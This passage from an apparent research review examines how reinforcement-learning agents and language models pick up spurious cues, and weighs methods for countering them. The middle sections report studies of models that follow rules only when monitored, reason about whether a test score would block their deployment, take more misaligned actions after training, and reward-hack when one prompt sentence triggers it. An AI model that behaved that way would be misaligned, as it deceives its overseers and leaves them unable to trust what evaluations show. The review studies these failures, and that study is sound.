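Each condition had one training run of 30 steps, with 64 questions per step, so the agent saw each question about twice. Chance differences between test questions cannot account for a rise of 39 points, but how much the effect varies between runs is unknown because each cue had only one. Ranking the three cues by these figures would be unwise, especially since their order differs between the two test sets.

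### Competence and the meaning of the cue

The other three cues suggested programming: a notebook cell header, the opening line of a Python script and a "code" tag. When these cues accompanied the maths questions in training, they caused few needless Python calls on factual questions. The largest increase was 5.2 points, for the script line. But the same line raised Python calls by 3.4 points in the untrained model and by 4.1 points in the agent trained without a cue, so training with the line added very little.

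Yang and colleagues think the difference comes from what the agent learned. During training, its accuracy on factual validation questions rose from about 45% to about 75%, while its accuracy on maths stayed between 45% and 50%. They propose that the agent associates a cue with a tool only once it can use that tool well. To separate this from any effect of the cues' meaning, they swapped the pairings, putting the programming cues with factual questions and the search cues with maths questions.

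| Type of cue | Attached to factual questions, which the agent learned | Attached to maths questions, which it did not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests searching | Searches on maths questions: +7.7 to +39.2 points | Python calls on factual questions: −1.2 to +2.2 points |
| Suggests programming | Searches on maths questions: 0 to +3.5 points | Python calls on factual questions: −0.3 to +5.2 points |

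Only search cues attached to factual questions had a large effect. Yang and colleagues conclude that competence makes a shortcut possible and that a match in meaning between cue and tool strengthens it. The results are consistent with this but are weak evidence for the claim about competence, because the task the agent learned and the one it failed to learn also differed in subject, tool and how much the tool helped. Any of these differences might explain why the shortcut formed in only one task.

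Alternatively, shortcuts may form while an agent is learning a behaviour, regardless of how competent it becomes. Training on factual questions made successful searching more likely, and each update could also have strengthened the agent's response to anything else in the prompt, including the cue. An agent that had mastered searching before it saw the cue would be more competent but might learn no shortcut, because training would have little left to reinforce.

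How often the agent used Python also matters. If it solved most maths problems in writing, a cue attached to those problems would seldom have accompanied a Python call. The agent would then have had little correlation between cue and tool to learn, even though the numbers of questions were balanced.

The role of a cue's meaning is also uncertain, because the experimenters relied on their own judgment of which cues suggested which tool. They acknowledge that the answer-format instruction is not explicitly about searching, yet it had the largest effect of the three cues on DeepMath. It was also the only cue that came after the question.

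A better test of competence's role would keep the task, tool and cue the same and vary only the agent's skill. Experimenters could save an agent at several stages of learning to search, then give each copy the same further training with the cue. They could also continue the maths training until the agent learned to use Python well, then see whether the programming cues began to work. If competence is what matters, more capable agents would be more likely to learn such shortcuts.

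### How strong the correlation has to be

Using the answer-format instruction as the cue, Yang and colleagues also varied what share of the prompts containing it needed a search. When all of them did, the cue raised searches on DeepMath by 21.7 points. The increase was 12.1 points at 90%, 11.7 at 80% and zero at 70%. At 60% and 50%, it was 1.4 and 2.1 points, about the same as for the agent trained without a cue. On GSM8K, the increase was 8 to 10 points at shares of 80% and above, and less than 1 point at lower shares.

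At 70%, the cue still points to the right tool more often than not, so a policy that tracked the correlation would have kept some of the effect. The sudden drop suggests a threshold, but there was only one run at each level. The agreement between DeepMath and GSM8K is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same agents took both tests.

The reward ignored tool calls, but maths questions with the cue could still correct the agent, probably because it seldom searched on maths questions to begin with. Most of its right answers to those questions would then have come without a search, and rewarding them would have taught it not to search when the cue was present. The share of counterexamples needed was larger than in the mazes, but training was also far shorter.

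### Penalising unnecessary calls

Yang and colleagues' remedy rewards the choice of tool as well as the answer. A judge, the language model GPT-5 Nano, receives the question, the name of the tool and what the agent typed into it. It decides whether a competent model could have answered correctly without the tool. Each call that it considers unnecessary costs the agent half a point:

total reward = task reward − 0.5 × number of unnecessary calls

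A right answer with one unnecessary call therefore earns 0.5 instead of 1, and a right answer with three unnecessary calls earns −0.5, less than a wrong answer with none. Necessary calls earn no bonus, because a bonus would encourage the agent to make more of them.

Agents trained with this reward searched on at most 0.3% of maths questions, with or without the cue. When the cue was present, they were about 2 to 6 points more accurate on DeepMath and 6 to 10 points more accurate on GSM8K than agents trained with the cue but without the penalty.

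However, all the results for this reward come from maths questions, where the agent should never search. An agent that had stopped searching entirely would do just as well on them. Results for factual questions, with and without the penalty, would show whether the agent still searched when it needed to.

The judge's mistakes could lead an agent to give up searching. Suppose a search raises the chance of a right answer from 30% to 60%, but the judge wrongly rejects a proportion e of such searches, and each rejection lowers the expected reward by 0.5. The expected reward is then 0.6 − 0.5e with a search and 0.3 without one, so searching is worthwhile only if e is below 60%. If a search adds only 10 percentage points, e must be below 20%.

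The judge is likely to make some mistakes because it has to assess a hypothetical "competent model" instead of the actual agent. A larger model may have learned a fact that a smaller one has to look up. The judge is also a prompted language model, so it may have shortcuts of its own. But when it is accurate, it provides information about the task variable that does not depend on the cue, which the final-answer reward leaves out. Using the judge also doesn't require anyone to know what the cue is.

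### Irrelevant prompts that steer a model

In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for irrelevant text that already affects existing models, rather than planting cues as Yang and colleagues did. One model wrote instructions on topics such as tone, ritual or persona, and a filter rejected any containing task-related words. The search kept the highest-scoring instructions, varied them and repeated the process.

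On reasoning and general-knowledge tests, the instructions it found often worked as well as standard prompting methods, and sometimes better. Other instructions made models favour the first option in multiple-choice questions. But plain commands were much better at controlling the largest model's numerical answers, and an instruction found for one model and test usually had little effect on another.

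The study suggests that many irrelevant features of a prompt can affect a model's behaviour, and reinforcement learning could strengthen the effect of any of them. It does not show that reinforcement learning causes this sensitivity, because the models' weights stayed fixed and the experiment did not compare a model before and after reinforcement learning. These instructions may also not be spurious cues, since there is no evidence that they accompanied right answers in training. Running the same search before and after reinforcement learning would show whether it strengthens these effects.

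### Signs of being tested

A prompt may also contain signs that the model is being tested, such as an invented company or an unusually neat dilemma. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness. These signs can be accurate and still act as spurious cues, because being tested does not usually change which action is right. If good behaviour accompanied the signs in training, a policy may learn to behave well only when they are present.

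This correlation is hard to keep out of training because developers can reward only the behaviour they observe. Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Natural Schemers* that if every training episode is monitored, a model that always follows the rules earns the same reward as one that follows them only when watched. In the terms used for mazes, training then contains no distinguishing levels. Developers could add episodes that appear unmonitored, but these would help only if the model could not tell that someone was still scoring them.

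Mitrani Hadida and colleagues used fine-tuning to give a model certain values and background knowledge, then trained it with reinforcement learning on monitored episodes only, rewarding work quality and compliance with company policy. Afterwards, its behaviour differed much more between monitored and unmonitored episodes. A control model without the added values developed no such difference in two of the three environments, and only some in the third. The reward alone was therefore not enough to produce the effect. The experimenters chose task wordings that tended to bring out the reasoning they wanted to study, so the result is weak evidence of how common that reasoning is.

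In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied part of the reinforcement learning that OpenAI used to improve the capabilities of its widely used reasoning model o3, before any safety training. They tested the model's alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend, using tests it had not trained on. The share of responses that mentioned the possibility of such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% over the training they studied. In tests of capability, the share remained zero.

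This compares one model at two points in training, so it cannot separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of further training in general. The measure also counts only what the model writes in its reasoning. In one scenario the researchers examined closely, the model reasoned more and more about who might be checking its work, but its rate of misaligned actions ended up close to where it started.

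Two scenarios in the same study come close to counterfactual evaluation. In both, the model was told it was taking a test, but in one a high score would prevent its deployment, and in the other a low score would. Reasoning about the test increased over training only when a high score would prevent deployment, so it depended on the consequences as well as on cues that the model was being tested.

Later safety training had uneven effects. In a scenario about falsifying records, reasoning about oversight and reward fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of responses, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to act well for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. But in the version of the test where a high score would prevent deployment, this reasoning rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of responses, and misaligned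 actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

### Recognising a test and acting on it

Current models are fairly good at recognising tests when asked to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to rate records of tests and of real use by how test-like they seemed. For a randomly drawn pair with one record of each kind, the chance that a model rated the test as more test-like ranged from 76% to 89% across models, where guessing would give 50%. This measures only the ability to recognise tests, since the models judged finished records and were not acting in them.

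The ratings were also affected by a spurious cue, which was the model that had written each real-use record. This explained 11% of the variation in the ratings, and every judge rated the Claude records as the most like real use. A judge's apparent ability to distinguish tests from real use can therefore partly reflect differences in the writing model's style. Li and colleagues recommend using real-use records from the same family of models as the judge, and offer a statistical correction for when these are not available.

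Language models can learn to tell test prompts from ordinary conversations without reinforcement learning. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a direction in the internal activity of each of six open models that partly separated the two. In the Olmo models, whose developers publish versions from several stages of training, this direction was present before any fine-tuning, became clearer after supervised fine-tuning (training to imitate example responses), and changed little after that. But the tests and the conversations came from different collections and may have differed in topic and style, so the direction may not represent being tested.

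The evidence on whether behaviour changes with awareness is mixed:

- *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%. It also cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that awareness stated in a model's reasoning has a limited effect on what the model does.
- Bharadwaj, on the AI Alignment Forum, summarises research from Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute that reached a different conclusion. In that research, newer open models mentioned being tested more often, and this made them appear safer than they were.
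- According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Anthropic adjusted the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress such awareness. In some scenarios designed to tempt it, the model then became more likely to take misaligned actions.

Part of the disagreement may come from treating all awareness of being tested as the same. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it wrote that the user was testing its limits. If awareness of a test can accompany either more or less compliance, an average over both kinds may show no change. This is a correlation, and the requests that suggested each kind of test may have differed in other ways.

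Counting only the cases where a model says it is being tested may also miss part of the effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that knowledge about evaluations acquired in training may make models safer even when they never mention a test. It describes models trained to add type hints (optional labels) to Python code only during evaluations, so the hints show when a model has recognised a test without mentioning it.

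None of these comparisons isolates reinforcement learning as the cause. To do that, researchers would need to give a model the same tasks with and without signs that it is being tested, both before and after reinforcement learning.

### Inoculation prompting

Yang and colleagues' agents learned to act on an unwanted cue. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that creates such a dependence on purpose. If the training data contain an unwanted behaviour, the developer adds an instruction requesting that behaviour to the training prompts. The model can then learn to associate the behaviour with the instruction, which the developer leaves out when the model is in use. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes this as moving the triggers for the behaviour outside the range of ordinary prompts.

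Wichers and colleagues tested the method only with supervised fine-tuning. One of their four experiments involved a spurious correlation. A model learned to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 0 to 2. The test data reversed this correlation, so a model that relied on mentions of ambiance would do badly.

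With the inoculation method, the training prompts included a statement that reviews mentioning ambiance had higher scores. The best version of this instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost because of the correlation. Instructions that named something else, such as food or shoe size, worked much less well, so merely changing the prompt between training and test does not explain the benefit. The results are averages over at least ten training runs.

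In the other experiments, the method reduced code written only to pass the visible tests, agreement with users' wrong answers, and rude replies. Its effect depended on the wording of the instruction. For example, telling the model to "behave" as if a user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" as if it was. Instructions that produced the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training usually worked better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases. Preliminary results from two of the experiments suggested that the protection weakened with longer training.

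To use inoculation, the developer has to know about the unwanted behaviour beforehand and be able to describe it. The instruction can also still trigger the behaviour after training. When the test prompt told the inoculated model to use ambiance, the model relied on ambiance more than one trained without inoculation did.

These results do not carry over directly to reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the example responses are fixed, so adding an instruction changes only what the model associates with them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, so an instruction to misbehave will probably make it misbehave more often, and training will then have more misbehaviour to reinforce. Wichers and colleagues suggest generating responses from the ordinary prompt and adding the instruction only when updating the model, but they left this for later work.

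*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) tested inoculation with reinforcement learning, using an instruction that encouraged reward hacking. Inoculation suppressed reward hacking "only partially and inconsistently". Average hacking rates ranged from 23% to 45% across the four conditions, with large variation within each.

*Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for studying how reward hacking emerges when a program checks the answers, gives a much more favourable result. Two models exploited a loophole nearly 100% of the time with an added sentence in the prompt, and almost never without it. Whatever training method produces this split, the models can still exploit the loophole, and whether they do depends on one sentence. A user who happened to write something similar might trigger the behaviour, just as the web-index label triggered searches on maths questions.

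## Trials of methods that remove the cue or hedge against it

Inoculation works only if someone can describe the unwanted behaviour, just as deleting the opponent from a Pong agent's inputs requires knowing that the opponent is the cue. Several general methods are designed to work with less knowledge. Some keep only the signals whose relation to reward stays the same across several sets of training data. Others generate artificial experience in which the usual correlations no longer hold. Still others train the agent to act well without knowing which signal to trust.

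### Keeping what is stable

In *Invariant Policy Learning*, Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021) studied contextual bandits, which are single-step tasks in which an agent sees some signals, chooses an action and receives a reward. An "environment" here is one set of conditions for collecting data, such as a single hospital. In their main example, a hidden variable U raises the reward for action 0 and lowers it for action 1, and the agent sees a signal equal to γU plus noise. In an environment where γ is 1, a positive signal means action 0 is probably better. In one where γ is −1, the same signal favours action 1, so an agent trained only in the first environment chooses badly in the second.

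The hidden-goal grid can show how a second training environment helps. Suppose two designers each make half the training levels. The sensor reading is right 90% of the time in both sets. The floor colour matches the goal's side in 99% of the first designer's levels and 85% of the second's, or 92% overall, so an agent trained on the pooled levels does best by following the colour.

The invariance condition compares the environments instead of pooling them. For a subset S of the signals, and a policy π that uses only those signals, it requires

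E^{π,e}[R | X_S = x] = E^{π,f}[R | X_S = x]

for every pair of environments e and f and every value x. In words, the signals in S must predict the same average reward everywhere. The reading passes, because following it earns 0.90 in both sets. The colour fails, because following it earns 0.99 in one set and 0.85 in the other. Using both signals also fails: when they disagree, the reading is right in 8% of the first designer's levels and 61% of the second's.

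The algorithm tests every subset, trains a policy on each one that passes and keeps the policy with the highest estimated reward. In the grid, it would keep the policy that uses the reading. This policy scores two points lower in training than the one that follows colour, but if a third designer matched colours only 10% of the time, it would still score 90%, compared with 10% for the colour policy.

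Suppose that both designers match colours 92% of the time. Following the colour then earns 0.92 in both sets, so the colour passes the test, and the algorithm selects it because it earns more than the reading. More levels from the same designers would show the same pattern and so would not correct the mistake. Saengkyongam and colleagues therefore have to assume that any relation that is stable across the training environments is stable everywhere. This assumption requires training environments that differ enough. CoinRun is the extreme case, because running right works equally well however one divides its training levels into environments.

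The method also needs a record of which environment each example came from, and shuffling the data into one pool erases that record.

### What the guarantee covers

Under these assumptions, the best invariant policy does at least as well in every environment as a policy that always takes the same action. Saengkyongam and colleagues also prove that it has the best worst-case performance, assuming that the possible environments include some where the unstable signal carries no information about the hidden variable. Without that condition, an unstable cue can still be worth using. For example, if the floor colour were never less than 95% reliable, following it would work better than following the reading in every environment.

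*Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* (2023) uses a weaker requirement: the difference in reward between actions must be stable, but the reward itself can vary. This is enough because an agent only needs to know which action is better. The paper reports that, in a partly simulated study of mobile health advice, policies built on this condition did better in new environments than policies using the full context.

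The test must also account for the policy that collected the data. If that policy followed the floor colour, its rewards would average 0.99 in the first designer's levels and 0.85 in the second's for either value of the reading. The reading would then appear unstable, but only because of how that policy acted. Saengkyongam and colleagues correct for this by resampling the records to imitate a policy that uses only the signals under test. The behaviour-invariant encoders for stored data address a similar problem.

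They also show that invariance isn't needed when the agent observes every variable that matters. The best policy on the pooled data is then already optimal in the worst case, given enough data covering all the signal values. In the grid, a policy trained on pooled data therefore gains from the shortcut only when an imperfect reading leaves the goal's side partly hidden.

The trial on medical data used records of about 5,700 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies from person to person. The policies chose a low, medium or high dose. The researchers grouped the hospitals' research teams into four environments that roughly corresponded to continents, then tested on each environment after training on the other three. The invariant policies did about as well as policies that ignored the environments, so there was apparently no harmful shift to correct.

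They then hid two genetic factors and added an artificial signal whose relation to those factors changed between environments. The invariant method did better than the alternatives in most of the test environments. In one, it failed to reject the artificial signal, possibly because the signal behaved too similarly in the other three. Real differences between hospitals could be just as hard to detect. Testing every subset also quickly requires a lot of computation, since even ten signals have 1,024 subsets.

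### Invariant prediction over many steps

In a task with many steps, an agent needs to predict more than the immediate reward. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) studies families of tasks that share hidden states, dynamics and reward but differ in their observations. For example, a robot's camera may move while its body and job stay the same. In a block MDP, each observation fully identifies the hidden state.

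Invariant causal prediction is a statistical method for finding the causes of a target variable by testing which variables predict it in the same way in every environment. Zhang and colleagues apply it repeatedly:

1. Find the variables that predict the reward.
2. Find the variables that predict the next values of those variables.
3. Continue until the search adds nothing new.

In CartPole, the cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the reward, but the search must also keep their velocities because these determine where the cart and pole will be later. Zhang and colleagues prove that the full set of the reward's direct and indirect causes is sufficient in every environment of the family if each environment alters a single variable. Finding that set requires suitable variation between training environments, and one environment may not be enough.

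This version works only with a list of linearly related variables. For images, the researchers train an encoder together with a model that predicts what happens next. They also train a separate classifier to identify which environment an image came from using the encoder's output, and they train the encoder to prevent this.

Zhang and colleagues tested the image version on a simulated running robot with differently coloured backgrounds. When trained on two backgrounds, it made better predictions on new ones than a model trained on one background or on pooled data from both. It also did better than invariant risk minimisation, a method that seeks features for which the same final predictor is best in every environment. They found that method very hard to tune.

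In the reinforcement learning trial, the agent had to swing up and balance a pole. The observation included extra copies of the true state, multiplied by 1 in one training environment, by 2 in the other, and by 3 at test. The experimenters also added noise to the true readings but not to the copies, which gave the agent a reason to prefer the copies. Over ten seeds, the invariant method had a much smaller gap between training and test returns than SAC trained on the pooled data. This is good evidence that an invariant representation can help an agent that learns by reward, but the task was small and the experimenters deliberately changed the cue's relation to the state during training.

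The assumptions also exclude many contextual tasks. For example, if the controls are normal in one environment and reversed in another, an encoder trained to hide which environment the agent is in would remove the information the policy needs to tell which controls apply.

### Breaking the correlation in simulation

When the training data do not vary enough, an algorithm can try to supply the missing combinations of conditions. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing is not Believing*, give the example of a self-driving car that meets heavy traffic by day and little traffic at night. Daylight and traffic occur together because both depend on the sun and human activity, which the car does not observe, and not because daylight causes traffic. If a special event brings heavy traffic at night, a policy that has learned to expect little traffic in the dark may fail.

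They describe such tasks as state-confounded MDPs. At each step a hidden variable c, the confounder, helps to determine several parts of the next state:

s_i(next) ~ P_i(· | s, a, c), with c drawn from P_c

Here s_i is one part of the state, such as brightness or traffic density. In ordinary training, P_c stays fixed, so the parts keep their usual correlation. The robust version seeks the policy with the best return under the worst distribution of c within a distance σ of P_c:

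maximise over π: minimum over P within σ of P_c of J(π, P)

Earlier robust methods allow small changes to the whole transition rule, equally in every direction. A small allowance may not include a busy road at night, and a large one includes many situations that could never occur. Ding and colleagues prove that, for large shifts in the confounder, there are tasks where the older kind of robust policy falls short by at least T/8 over an episode of T steps, with rewards between 0 and 1. They constructed those tasks for the proof, so the theorem doesn't show how common such tasks are.

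Their algorithm, RSC-SAC, does not need to identify the confounder. It picks one part of a recorded state at random and replaces it with the value from another recorded state, chosen to maximise

(difference in the chosen part)² / (total squared difference in the other parts)

Suppose the current state has brightness 1.0, traffic 0.9 and speed 0.5. One candidate has values of 0.0, 0.1 and 0.5, which gives a ratio of 1/0.64, or about 1.6. Another has values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, which gives 0.01/0.01, or 1. The algorithm takes the brightness value from the first candidate, which has the higher ratio, and puts it into the current state. The result is a dark road with heavy traffic, a combination the car never encountered.

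The method then uses a learned model to predict the next state and reward from the altered state. A penalty encourages the model to use as few inputs as possible for each prediction, so it should leave out brightness if brightness is unnecessary for predicting how other cars move. The policy trains on a mixture of real and altered experience.

Ding and colleagues tested this on four driving tasks and four robot-arm tasks that they designed to contain spurious correlations. One of the correlated parts was irrelevant in half the tasks, while in the rest both parts mattered but their usual pairing did not, as with the positions of a door and its handle. The table gives scores before and after the correlation changed, scaled so that ordinary SAC scores 1 in training conditions. DBC is an earlier method that tries to learn invariant features.

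| Task | Correlation | SAC | DBC | RSC-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness (driving) | One part irrelevant | 1.00 → 0.56 | 0.75 → 0.52 | 0.92 → 0.99 |
| CarType (driving) | One part irrelevant | 1.00 → 0.63 | 0.86 → 0.45 | 0.96 → 1.03 |
| Lift (robot arm) | One part irrelevant | 1.00 → 0.58 | 0.27 → 0.12 | 0.96 → 0.98 |
| Wipe (robot arm) | One part irrelevant | 1.00 → 0.16 | 0.31 → 0.19 | 0.92 → 0.85 |
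| Behavior (driving) | Both parts matter | 1.00 → 0.13 | 0.78 → 0.16 | 1.06 → 1.02 |
| Crossing (driving) | Both parts matter | 1.00 → 0.81 | 0.85 → 0.68 | 0.96 → 1.04 |
| Stack (robot arm) | Both parts matter | 1.00 → 0.26 | 0.12 → 0.03 | 1.04 → 0.77 |
| Door (robot arm) | Both parts matter | 1.00 → 0.08 | 0.01 → 0.01 | 0.98 → 0.61 |

RSC-SAC had the highest score in all eight changed tasks, and it lost little or nothing in training conditions. The other robust methods in the comparison mostly did no better than SAC and sometimes did worse. DBC scored below SAC in six of the changed tasks, but in the arm tasks it had hardly learned the original task, so those scores are weak evidence about shortcuts.

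The swaps and the learned model both contributed to RSC-SAC's gain. In the Behavior task, the score fell from 1.02 to 0.66 without the swaps and to 0.41 without the model's new predictions. Penalising large weights in ordinary SAC helped when one part was irrelevant but not when both parts mattered, so a preference for fewer inputs does not explain the whole gain. RSC-SAC worked well when it altered between 20% and 70% of the data, but above 80% it did badly in both training and changed conditions.

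A random swap can also break a real relation. If wet roads lengthen braking distances, exchanging parts of the state may produce physically impossible combinations. The model's predictions about a dark, busy road also can't be checked against the data, because no recorded episode contains one. The trials used short lists of state variables, and swapping brightness between two camera images would be much harder.

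### Causal world models and feature masks

A model that captured the game's real rules would avoid the unchecked predictions. In *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) tried to recover such rules for the Atari games Pong and Freeway. Their tool, COMET, detects the objects on the screen and matches their properties to values in the game's memory. It then searches for short equations that predict how those values change, and uses a language model to label what each value means.

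COMET found most of the right variables from a single human-played episode of about 8,000 steps. In Pong, however, it was misled by the correlation it was meant to protect agents from, between the opponent's paddle and the ball. It incorrectly identified the ball's speed as the source of the paddle's speed. The paddle is programmed to follow the ball's position, but the two speeds nearly always match, and the search favoured the simpler equation.

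Dillies and colleagues suggest changing the ball's speed in memory to see whether the paddle's rule changes with it. That would settle the question, because the intervention separates two quantities that always appear together in observations. They had carried out such interventions by hand but had not built them into COMET. The method also needs access to the game's memory, and they report no agent trained on the resulting model, so whether it helps against shortcuts is untested.

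The most direct remedy is a hard feature mask, which sets chosen inputs to zero before they reach the policy. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* used one in its CartPole experiment to remove the eight added features. The result confirms that those features caused the failure, but the experiment does not test a method for finding them.

### Hedging and gathering information

Masks, swaps and invariance tests all aim to give the agent the right rule before deployment. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that an agent trained on a limited number of contexts should also prepare for having learned the wrong rule.

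In a hypothetical example, a robot zookeeper must find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which succeeds 95% of the time, or read a hand-drawn map of their exact location. Standard training favours the map because the robot can learn to read every training map perfectly. But if it reads only 80% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows would be better.

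The map is not a spurious cue, because it really does show where the otters are. The robot's uncertainty comes from not having seen enough maps to learn how to read them all. Ghosh and colleagues treat this uncertainty as a hidden part of the state. Many possible tasks M are consistent with the training data D, and the agent does not know which of them is real. It should therefore maximise

average of J(π, M) over M drawn from P(M | D)

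They call the resulting problem an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent does not see the whole state. "Epistemic" refers to the agent's lack of knowledge. So a task can be fully observed in the ordinary sense but still partially observed for an agent with limited training.

Their first experiment turned image classification into a task with several steps. The agent had to guess what an image showed, lost a point for each wrong guess and tried again until it was right. When a DQN agent guessed wrong on a new image, it repeated its guess because it had never needed a second guess in training.

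Suppose three labels have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and an episode allows 20 guesses. Repeating the most likely label loses an average of 8 points. Trying the labels from most to least likely loses an average of 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 points. If the agent cannot remember its earlier guesses, its best policy is to guess at random in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities, which loses about 1.7 points. All these policies would score the same on images the agent had already learned to recognise.

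This is why random actions help some agents generalise, but the right amount of randomness depends on the situation. Ghosh and colleagues prove that adding noise without regard to the agent's uncertainty can perform arbitrarily badly. They also show that the best policy may choose an action that is not optimal in any of the possible tasks. Looking through the windows is an example, since walking straight to the otters would be quicker in each zoo.

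The LEEP algorithm trains four PPO policies on overlapping random samples of the training levels and penalises each for departing from a combined policy, which gives weight to any action that at least one of the four favours. With 200 training levels per game, LEEP had higher test returns than PPO in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and about the same in BigFish, averaged over five seeds. With only 50 levels in Maze, PPO's test return fell below that of the untrained policy during training, while LEEP's did not.

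These experiments test generalisation from few levels, not reliance on a planted cue. Hedging protects an agent only if it considers the intended rule as a possibility. In CoinRun, an agent unsure whether the goal was the coin or the wall could hedge by collecting the coin on its way to the wall. But LEEP would probably not produce that uncertainty, because the coin is beside the wall in every sample of levels and all four policies could learn the same shortcut.

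### Using context instead of discarding it

An agent can do better than hedge if it finds out which environment it is in, an advantage that invariant methods lose. In the example of the two level designers, an agent that knew who designed its level could follow the colour in the first designer's levels and the reading in the second's. It would succeed 94.5% of the time, compared with 92% for the pooled policy and 90% for the invariant one.

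Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2024), in *Context is Environment*, make this argument for supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples and takes no actions. Their method, in-context risk minimisation (ICRM), gives a transformer earlier unlabelled inputs from the same environment before it classifies a new one. Unlabelled inputs can help identify the environment. In the grid, colour and reading agree in about 89% of the first designer's levels and 78% of the second's, so a run of levels would reveal the designer even if the agent never learned where the goals were.

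On handwritten characters from new writers, ICRM classified 78.7% correctly without context and 87.8% with 100 earlier characters, compared with 79.3% for standard training. On tumour images from a new hospital, ICRM scored 92.0% without context, compared with 68.6% for standard training, and adding context did not improve its score. ICRM's gain on the tumour images must therefore have come from how the model was trained, not from adapting to the new hospital. Its larger network does not explain the gain, because the same architecture trained without context scored only 50.1%.

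However, these tests involved new handwriting, image corruptions and hospitals, not the shifts in correlation that expose a shortcut, which Gupta and colleagues left to future work. They also warn that a model could use its context to focus on a harmful spurious correlation that is strong in the current environment.

Another supervised study, *In-Context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues, 2026), shows that this risk is real. The researchers trained transformers to classify an image after seeing a series of labelled examples. One task was to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds when most waterbirds appeared against water and most landbirds against land. The usual training method produced models that ignored the examples. Their accuracy on the hardest combinations of bird and background was about the same after 512 examples as after two,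 and much lower than on the common combinations.

Harutyunyan and colleagues shuffled the order of the image features in each training series, so that the model could not memorise one fixed rule and had to learn from the examples. They also kept the correlation in the examples but removed it from the images that the model had to classify. This taught the model that the background could be unreliable even when it predicted the label in every example. This second change made a large difference when they strengthened the background signal.

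The resulting models matched and sometimes beat standard training and a method that minimises error in the worst-off group. But models trained on one task did not generalize to unfamiliar tasks with spurious features. Training on many synthetic tasks improved generalization, though less reliably when the new cue was strong. The second change also requires someone to label the background in the training images. It is the supervised counterpart of adding distinguishing levels, and it requires the same knowledge of the cue as a feature mask.

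An agent trained by reinforcement learning has an advantage over these classifiers because it can act to test its context. But it will learn to do this only if testing improves its return in training. If following the colour always worked in training, checking would not have improved the return, even for an agent with a long memory.

### How hard it is to beat pooled training

Standard supervised training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools all the data and minimises the average error. Gupta and colleagues write that no earlier method designed to work in new environments convincingly outperforms ERM, citing several comparisons on standard benchmarks. The closest equivalent to ERM in reinforcement learning is to maximise average return over all the training levels, as domain randomisation does.

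Some of the evidence from agents fits the same pattern. The invariant policies gave no benefit on the original warfarin data, and DBC usually scored below SAC. Invariant risk minimisation did poorly in both trials by Zhang and colleagues. A penalty for using unstable features can remove useful information and adds settings that are hard to choose without data from the test environment.

The pattern may also depend on what the benchmarks contain. In the example with two level designers, the pooled policy beats the invariant one whenever colours in the new levels match more than 90% of the time. Pooling would therefore do better on a benchmark of mild, natural shifts, and invariance would do much better on one that reversed the colours. In the warfarin study, both results appeared with the same patients, depending on whether the experimenters had added an unstable signal.

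Pooling may also be a weaker baseline for agents than for classifiers. Ghosh and colleagues argue that it works for classification when training and test examples come from the same distribution, but that it can fail in reinforcement learning even then, because an agent that gets several attempts should not act as if its first guess must be right. Average return also depends on which states the policy visits, so pooling more levels does not prevent policy confounding.

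Most supervised benchmarks fix the data in advance, but an agent's designer can often change the training data. Regret-based environment design raises the share of levels where the shortcut fails, and the penalty for unnecessary tool calls gives a language-model agent information that the final answer leaves out. So while the poor record of methods limited to a fixed set of examples is a good reason to doubt invariance penalties for agents, it is a much weaker reason to doubt methods that collect new evidence.
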